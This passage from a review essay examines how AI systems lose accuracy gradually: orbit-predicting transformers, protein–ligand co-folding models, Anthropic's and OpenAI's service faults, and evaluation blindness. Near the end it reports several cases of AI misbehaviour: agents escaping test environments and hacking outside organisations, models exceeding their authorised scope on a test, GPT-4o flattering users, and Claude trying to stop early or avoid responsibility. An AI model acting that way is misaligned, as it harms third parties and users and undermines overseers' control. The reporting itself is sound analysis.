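The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of an oracle that had the true state.

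The formulas suggest that the model's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and say the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and test set, and a formula search may fit different noise each time if the predictions are inaccurate.

The oracle also had an advantage, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and so is hard to infer from the planet's positions. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the model two true forces from each test system. When they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the search still returned a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

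General language models did little better. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of 450 positions, with the force filled in at ten of them. The prompt labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Their training data surely included Newton's law, so they presumably failed to identify it as the relevant rule or to calculate with it. The test was small, companies have since replaced these models, and the researchers couldn't run the full probe on them.

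### Was the physics missing or overwritten?

The main published criticism is that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the readout's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model had computed something useful about force.

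Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the model's record of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. This could explain the failure on our solar system, but it is a weaker explanation for the larger experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5.

A readout can also show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The readout was approximate, with an average error of about 25%. Both studies could be right if the model encodes something close to force but doesn't use it when learning a new task. Someone who fine-tunes a model for practical use would still get the bad predictions.

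In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours, and its internal map of space was still distorted after training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the model more robust to its own errors.

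What linear readouts could recover from the model depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, they recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse well.

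A transformer can learn to represent Newtonian force if its inputs favour that solution. This is good evidence that the architecture itself doesn't prevent it, although the experiment was simpler than the original. The star's mass never changed, and the researchers used readouts rather than testing how the model learned new tasks.

The training objective may matter too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. They also trained the model to predict its own next internal state, and reported significant gains on tests of world modelling and planning.

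### Drug molecules in pockets that no longer fit

Many drugs work by sitting in a pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models* predict the protein's shape together with the position, or *pose*, of the smaller molecule, called a *ligand*. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within about 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. On one standard test, AlphaFold3 got about 81% of poses right without being told where the pocket was, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

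Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether these predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They changed every amino acid (a building block of the protein) whose side chain was within 3.5 Å of the ligand, in three ways:

- *Removal* replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ligand.
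- *Packing* replaced them all with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket.
- *Inversion* replaced each with one that differed strongly in size and polarity.

The first test case was CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. The researchers changed 11 of its amino acids and ran AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. After removal, all four models kept ATP in the same binding position. After packing, RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 still placed ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. ATP also remained in the pocket after inversion.

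CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested MEK1 with an inhibitor that was not in the data. Three models predicted nearly the same pose after every alteration to the protein, while RoseTTAFold failed even on the unaltered protein.

Finally, they ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed the same after each alteration. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold3 still placed 42% to 52% of ligands in the measured pose after the alterations, compared with 78% before.

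An unchanged pose is not always a mistake. The researchers ran physics simulations of CDK2, in which ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the natural pocket, 42% after removal, and 0% after packing or inversion. Removal is therefore a weak test, while packing and inversion are much stronger. The study reports no such simulations for the 285 complexes, so some of those altered pockets might still hold their ligands.

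The researchers also altered a ligand, adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time. In simulation, it stayed bound 91% of the time unmodified, 81% with one methyl group and 6% with two. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out of the binding pocket only gradually, and Boltz-1 kept it near the pocket even with every group added. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first group, which the simulations suggest was too early.

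Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs are partly responsible. Most co-folding models rely heavily on related proteins from a database. If a few amino acids change, the database search will probably return the same relatives, which leaves much of the input unchanged.

In drug discovery, a plausible pose is therefore weak evidence that a molecule binds or that particular contacts hold it in place. The pose could be especially misleading when a mutation makes a protein resistant to a drug, since the model might still place the drug where it bound before the mutation. Masters and colleagues recommend checking for overlapping atoms, repeating predictions with small changes, and confirming important results with physics-based simulations or experiments.

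Replacing a whole pocket is an extreme test, but models can also mispredict the effects of smaller changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured structural changes from single mutations. AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations that strongly changed the structure.

### New molecules and newer models

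*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell as the systems became less similar to the training data, and the researchers concluded that the models largely memorise binding positions. A common filter, which treats a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches a training protein, missed many systems with the same pocket and binding position as one in the training data.

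Training Boltz-2 on more than 25,000 additional database entries made more of the test systems familiar but didn't seem to improve accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Adding physical constraints to Boltz-1 fixed most of the impossible geometry, but the model still depended on familiar poses, so a check for overlapping atoms will miss many wrong predictions.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), which compared predictions with 489 previously unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right and Boltz-2 got 53%. A conventional docking program, which fits ligands into a fixed pocket using approximate physics, got 40%. AlphaFold3's accuracy had no meaningful relationship with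 how chemically similar a ligand was to those in the training data.

These results don't necessarily conflict. All the Mac1 ligands bound in the same site, and up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were already in public databases. Škrinjar and colleagues measured similarity by pocket and pose, so a chemically new ligand in a familiar position could still count as similar. AlphaFold3 also did poorly when the protein changed shape. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop opened, and only 4 of the 19 in which the backbone flipped.

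*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, November 2026) found evidence of both physics and memorisation in Boltz-2. When a second drug occupied one pocket of the protein p38α, the model moved the first drug to another pocket, as in experiments, though these poses were in its training data. But it gave the small protein chignolin only a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded state, compared with about 45% in experiments.

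### Why ordinary tests can't tell the rules apart

Two rules that give the same answer on every test item get the same score, however many items there are. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws agree as long as a planet orbits undisturbed. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but a model that continued the old ellipse would predict that it keeps orbiting.

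Similarly, placing a ligand where it sits in related proteins usually gives the same answer as placing it where the forces hold it, because related proteins tend to have similar pockets. Altering the pocket makes the two rules give different answers. Asking the orbit model for a force instead of a position likewise distinguishes the right rule from the wrong one.

### Whether this is a structural mismatch

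In the general case, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies is inherently serial. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, by Liu and colleagues, bases this claim on Fredkin and Toffoli's 1982 design for a computer made of billiard balls. Balls bouncing off walls and each other can be arranged to carry out any computation, so the argument about Rule 110 applies to them too.

But Vafa and colleagues left out the small gravitational pulls between planets, so each planet followed its own ellipse, and a standard equation gives its position at any date without working through the dates in between. Calculating the force at a known position takes even less computation. A shortage of serial steps is therefore a poor explanation for the model's failure.

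In the comparison between architectures, the transformer did worst on the line. Although this looks more like evidence of a mismatch, the architecture seems to have affected what the models learned easily, rather than what they could compute. The walker's position depends only on how many steps it took in each direction, which a parallel circuit can count. Mamba also did better than the transformer, despite having the same theoretical depth limit.

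The case for a mismatch is a little stronger for molecules. Most co-folding models are diffusion models, which start with random atomic positions and refine them over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that such a model can't solve inherently serial problems if each step uses a network of limited depth, however many steps it takes. This could matter for simulating how a protein moves. But detecting that a pocket is full requires only the distances between nearby atoms, which a model can check in parallel. Scarce data and inputs that barely change are simpler explanations for the failures in altered pockets.

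### When a predictive model is good enough

A model with the wrong rule can predict better than one with the right rule if new cases resemble the old ones. In Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' experiment, the models that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions than the model that represented forces, because using many past positions made them less sensitive to noise. Someone who only wants to know where an undisturbed planet will be next year has no reason to prefer the force model.

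The Mac1 results also support using co-folding when chemists are modifying ligands for a pocket they know well. AlphaFold3 placed far more of these ligands correctly than docking did, and its confidence scores gave some indication of which poses were right. AlphaFold3 was less useful for deciding whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues tested it on hundreds of molecules that docking had chosen for three other proteins, and its confidence scores separated real binders from false positives less well than the docking scores did.

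## Faults in Anthropic's service that its tests missed

Researchers still disagree about why many models lose accuracy on orbits, long puzzles and documents. The causes are clearer for two periods, in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for weeks. The company eventually traced these losses to engineering faults and product decisions. Engineers could reverse the changes responsible, so a structural mismatch doesn't explain the losses. Because Anthropic has published what went wrong and when, the incidents show how sensitive its ordinary tests were to a real loss.

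The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models, listed from smallest to largest.

| What happened | Start | Fix or reversal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Nonsensical tokens appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
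| The likeliest token sometimes vanished | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 |
| Default reasoning effort fell to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction limited the length of responses | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

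### Three bugs in August and September 2025

On 5 August, some Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token input limit. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

Anthropic doesn't say how accurate the responses to misrouted requests were. If their accuracy was 20 points lower than normal, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points at first, which hardly any benchmark could detect, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

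The damage varied widely between users because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Some users got degraded answers for whole conversations while others saw nothing unusual, so their reports contradicted each other.

The second bug, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, was easier to see. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

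The third bug affected the random choice of each token. The software picks only from the most likely tokens, and finding them takes time because Claude's calculations run on many chips. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. But a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results and leave out the most likely token. If that token is the correct digit in a sum, for example, the model will write a wrong digit, and the user will get no warning.

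An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when they turned randomness off. In August 2025 they traced that problem to calculations that ran at different levels of numerical precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

The fault was hard to reproduce. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

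How quickly engineers fixed each fault may have depended as much on how many requests it affected as on how visible it was. The nonsensical tokens, which were easy to see, lasted at most eight days, while the misrouting lasted 30. But the misrouting affected few requests until 29 August, and engineers fixed it six days after that.

### Why the 2025 tests missed the loss

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system, and gave the new version to a small group first. Anthropic says these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the program fail and correct the line. A benchmark that grades only the finished program would show no loss, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

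The company also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

The public learned about the problems in stages. An early notice, quoted by Willison (2025), covered only 56.5 hours of lower quality on Opus 4.1, from 25 to 28 August, and said Opus 4 had the same issue. Anthropic reported the misrouting on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on 9 September, five weeks after it began and several days after the fix.

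In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also began checking for unexpected characters before each release.

### Two losses nobody had measured in 2026

The problems in 2026 came from Claude Code and related products, not from the models or the servers. Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the models directly, was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would not have detected the problems.

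Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, where it can see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break. By then the servers had discarded their stored copy of the conversation and would have to process the text again, so deleting the reasoning was meant to make resuming cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it delete old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block.

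Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so this fault, unlike the others, could cause performance to decline gradually within a session. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and said it used tools oddly. Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out faster, because the servers could no longer reuse their stored copies.

The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. But a test that works through each task without a long break would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the faulty change, with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 missed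 it.

The length limit was a more ordinary failure of test coverage. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

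While looking into the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

The reported 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, how many items were in the one that showed the drop, or whether 3% means percentage points. If it ran many evaluations, one could drop by 3% by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Detecting a 3-point drop reliably can take thousands of test items, so the original tests could have missed it even if they included the right kind of task.

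One user's account also leaves some doubt about the removal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported finding the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

### A loss Anthropic measured and accepted

Lower reasoning effort was a different kind of problem because the tests had detected the loss. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to freeze. Anthropic found that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" but was much faster on most tasks. It judged the speed worth the loss, made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message in the product.

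Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default. On 7 April the company reversed the decision, which it called the wrong trade-off.

A better benchmark might not have prevented this, because the dispute was over how large a loss was acceptable and for whom. Anthropic hasn't published the test results or broken them down by difficulty. A breakdown might matter because, in Li and colleagues' experiments on grouped problems, shorter thinking reduced accuracy mostly on problems that normally took a lot of thinking. If the same is true of coding, a slight average loss could be a serious one for people with the hardest tasks.

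Anthropic had told users about this change, but not about the bug that deleted reasoning. When Axios asked about the complaints in April for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained how to change the setting. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's explanation that users had found Claude was using too many tokens per task.

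Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company denied to Axios that this was behind the changes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell from this whether computing costs influenced the decision. Anthropic also says it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models themselves, but it knowingly chose a default that made the product slightly less capable.

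### Whether the 2025 remedies helped

The earlier remedies may have worked for the part of the system they covered. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the software running the models were unaffected. Continuous tests on live systems would make this easier to confirm, though the company doesn't say whether it relied on them.

They did much less for Claude Code itself. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but, as in 2025, had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they again looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

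After the second incident, Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence. These measures are well suited to problems like the one the length limit caused.

The remedies for the deletion bug are less convincing. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and the automated reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. But an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested public versions. Anthropic doesn't list a test of long sessions with breaks of over an hour, which would be a direct remedy.

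### What users noticed, and how well they measured it

In both years, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic credits the 2026 fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Users could see Claude forget a decision, repeat itself or use up their allowance too quickly, but these faults don't necessarily change the score of a finished task.

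This kind of detection depends on someone watching. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that quality drops in automated pipelines go unnoticed until several tasks later.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from one heavy user's logs. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, and Claude wrote the text. It tracks how Claude worked instead of whether the results were right:

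| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Measures like these need no answer key, so a company could monitor them continuously. They don't directly show that the code got worse, since an agent might read fewer files because it has become more efficient. But the user also interrupted Claude more often, with interruptions rising from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the last.

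The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well, because most of the decline in reading came in February, before the first change on the company's list. Either the list is incomplete or something else changed, such as the model, since Opus 4.6 came out that month. The figures for the first period are also less certain because they come from only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. In March the user was running many more agents at once, which could have affected the later results.

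In the report, a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour and it may not have been running earlier.

The report links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this changed only the display, not how much Claude thought. By the report's own estimates, most of the reduction in thinking happened before the reasoning was hidden.

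Other outside measurements are harder to use. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates and measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. The article doesn't say how the firm combined these measures or which periods it compared. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. This is weak evidence of a decline in March. According to *Mystery solved*, a news article about the April findings, the testing group BridgeMind saw Opus 4.6's accuracy fall from 83.3% to 68.3%. Critics objected that the two tests had covered different sets of tasks.

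A regular test with fixed tasks avoids that mistake. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs the current version of Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day. Its creators, who have no ties to the AI companies, started it because of the 2025 incident. Such a tracker tests the product that people use, which an API benchmark does not. It still needs enough tasks to distinguish a loss from chance variation, and it would reveal something like the deletion bug only if its tasks included a long break.

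Independent evidence therefore supports the complaints only in a general way. Anthropic is the only source for the share of misrouted requests, the 3% drop and the causes. Its two accounts of the 2025 faults also differ slightly. Anthropic's status page listed Sonnet 4 among the models with the token-selection bug, but in its later report the company said engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on that model.

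### Similar incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI had a comparable problem with its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September, although the main product statistics and employees' use showed no clear decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week testing possible causes one by one. The team also used predictive models to see which hardware, software versions and other factors were associated with users leaving.

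The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer. Performance also declined gradually in long conversations. When a conversation nearly fills the model's input limit, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions included summaries.

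The investigation may have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch reports finding one in a Codex version from 1 October, four weeks before the team published its findings. johnzfitch reported it on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and links to a fix that followed. If this account is right, the fault lasted for over three months, including a week when some of OpenAI's best engineers were looking for this kind of problem.

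User feedback can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual evaluations had looked good and that people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update within days.

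The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made the flattery worse. Users complain when a coding agent forgets their instructions because it gets in their way, but flattery is pleasant, so ratings may reward it even when it does harm. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns from human testers block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

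## Whether gradual loss gets fewer tests of its own, and why

After users complained about Claude and ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI promised new tests. If developers usually responded this way, gradual losses would eventually get as many tests of their own as dramatic failures do. Eight cases are too few to show how common this response is, but comparing them helps explain when someone writes a test.

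### The eight cases compared

The cases differ in what causes the loss and in how it looks on average and in a single run.

| Case | Likely cause | Average curve | A single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Limited depth on some tasks, shortcuts or poor learning on others | Gradual decline with more updates | One plausible wrong answer |
| Long exact procedures | Small errors that add up, possibly past a threshold | Gradual to near-collapse | Correct until the first wrong step |
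| Grouped problems and conversations | Shorter thinking, early guesses | Lower in groups, with a large drop once a task spans two messages | Varies widely between attempts |
| Planning | Disputed | Gradual in some models, near-collapse in others | A sensible plan with an illegal action |
| Delegated documents | Not established | Smooth decline over 20 edits | Nearly intact, then a large loss at once |
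| Weather extremes | Averaging, too few extreme examples | Errors grow as records become more extreme | A plausible forecast that is too mild |
| Orbits and molecules | Training that rewards prediction on familiar cases | High on familiar cases, lower on others | A plausible result from the wrong rule |
| Claude's service | Engineering faults and product decisions | Probably a small drop | Some sessions badly affected, others normal |

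They also differ in how people found the loss and what they did about it.

| Case | Exact checker? | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Yes | Researchers | Tests of rival theories |
| Long exact procedures | Yes | Researchers | A public dispute and replications |
| Grouped problems and conversations | For most tasks | Researchers | Repeat tests on newer models |
| Planning | Yes | Researchers | Harder tests, which newer models did well on |
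| Delegated documents | Only for reversible edits | Researchers | Work on safer editing tools |
| Weather extremes | Yes, after the event | Researchers | New comparisons using probabilities |
| Orbits and molecules | For orbits; measured structures for molecules | Researchers | Rival experiments and larger tests |
| Claude's service | Not for most users' work | Users | Reversals and new internal tests |

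A structural mismatch best explains only a few of these losses, such as small transformers' failure to compose permutations without chain of thought. On long exact procedures, noise explains more than mismatch does. Anthropic's performance losses came from faults and product decisions. Other cases fit none of these explanations. Weather models, for example, miss extremes partly because their training rewards averaged forecasts.

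Some reported losses may not be real, as critics said of BridgeMind's figures for Opus 4.6.

The cause of a problem affects how easy it is to write a test for it. An engineer who can reproduce a bug can check for it before every release. A small error rate shows up only over many long runs, which cost more.

Most of the cases had an exact checker, so the lack of one can't be the main reason people missed these losses. But it may help explain which losses researchers tested first. They had published tests of planning by 2022 and of long multiplication by 2023, both of which a program could grade. DELEGATE-52, whose designers had to find a new way to grade edits, came out only in April 2026. If researchers mostly test what they can grade easily, they will leave some sudden failures untested as well as some gradual ones.

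The tables can't show what share of gradual losses have tests. Researchers found seven of the eight by running experiments, so those seven had tests almost by definition.

### Six possible reasons for neglect

Six explanations for neglect seem plausible, and each fits at least one of the cases.

An average can hide a loss that affects only a few cases. Record heat is too rare to change a weather model's overall score much, and Anthropic's misrouting bug affected few requests at first. A rare dramatic failure also barely changes an average, but people are more likely to report it.

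Tests also stop before they are long enough to be difficult. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good at preserving documents after two interactions, and a difference appeared only in a longer test. Running 20 interactions takes ten times as many steps as running two, and a team that has seen only the good early scores has little reason to run the other 18.

Partial credit can make a model seem to have done fairly well on a task it failed. In the hardest virtual escape rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved most of the sub-problems but rarely escaped. Exact-match scores, in contrast, can make gradual loss look like sudden failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* used an all-or-nothing score, so errors that might have been accumulating slowly appeared as a collapse, which may have helped the paper reach the newspapers.

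Users often repair errors themselves. When a model gets lost in a conversation, starting again with all the details in one message usually works, and a user who gets an answer this way has little reason to report a problem. Models repair errors too. Anthropic said its 2025 tests missed the loss partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Some users do still report problems, and in 2026 their complaints and examples helped Anthropic find the faults.

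Gradual loss may have many causes, so no team has an obvious test to write. Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 overlapped and affected different users, whose reports contradicted each other. OpenAI investigated Codex and found several small problems but no single large one. Researchers can also have trouble identifying a single cause. They have attributed errors on later problems in a prompt to both shorter thinking and distracted attention, which would require different tests.

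Finally, calling a loss a "known limitation" can end the inquiry. Guo, Wu and Yiu estimated how many exact steps a model can manage. A developer who treated that estimate as a general limit might stop measuring and not discover that other models had gone far beyond it. Anthropic accepted the loss from lower reasoning effort as a trade-off and kept the setting for nearly five weeks. Among researchers, though, the label has sometimes prompted more inquiry, as when the suggestion that reasoning models faced fundamental barriers drew a reply within days.

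Dilution, short tests and partial credit explain how people can overlook a loss, and published numbers support all three. The other explanations concern why people who notice a loss might still not write a test for it. The evidence for those is much weaker, because it comes from a few incidents and nobody has checked whether those incidents are typical.

### What a visible incident sets in motion

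In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

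In October, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, asked both companies for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents.

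OpenAI also wrote a new test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The Hugging Face incident informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The neglect hypothesis predicts this sequence for dramatic failures. A breach has a date, a victim outside the company, and an investigator who can ask who allowed it, while a ledger that loses a few entries over 20 edits may have none of these.

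But the contrast is weak evidence of neglect, because the failures differ in potential damage as well as visibility. An agent that hacks other companies could do far more harm than one that misplaces an expense, so it makes sense for regulators and developers to give it more attention. Less dramatic failures can also lead to new tests. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after GPT-4o began flattering its users, and Anthropic promised broader evaluations after the complaints about Claude Code.

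### Evaluation blindness in public incidents

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, offers more systematic evidence about failures that monitoring misses. A system is *evaluation-blind* to a failure if every measurement in use gives a normal result while the system is failing. Bajaj writes this as

δ(*s*, *M*) = 0

where *s* is the failing state of the system and *M* is the set of measurements in use. The value of δ is 1 if at least one measurement is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise.

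In one of the examples, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's statements with the policy, so the error could not have changed any measurement.

The definition depends on which measurements people choose to run, so Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a known check would have caught. Most of the eight cases resemble the second kind. For instance, researchers could have scored weather forecasts on record-breaking days as soon as they had the forecasts.

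To estimate how common the problem is, Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and news articles. Another 14 incidents were composites based on anonymised business failures, and Bajaj left them out of the frequency estimates. Bajaj labelled an incident silent if no alert fired and people discovered it only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

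| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection with other software or data | 10 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 19 (53%) |

The 53% figure is fragile. It includes five evaluation failures, which are silent by definition because the measurement itself had failed. Without them, the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, chance alone would give the 53% figure an uncertainty range of about 37% to 68%.

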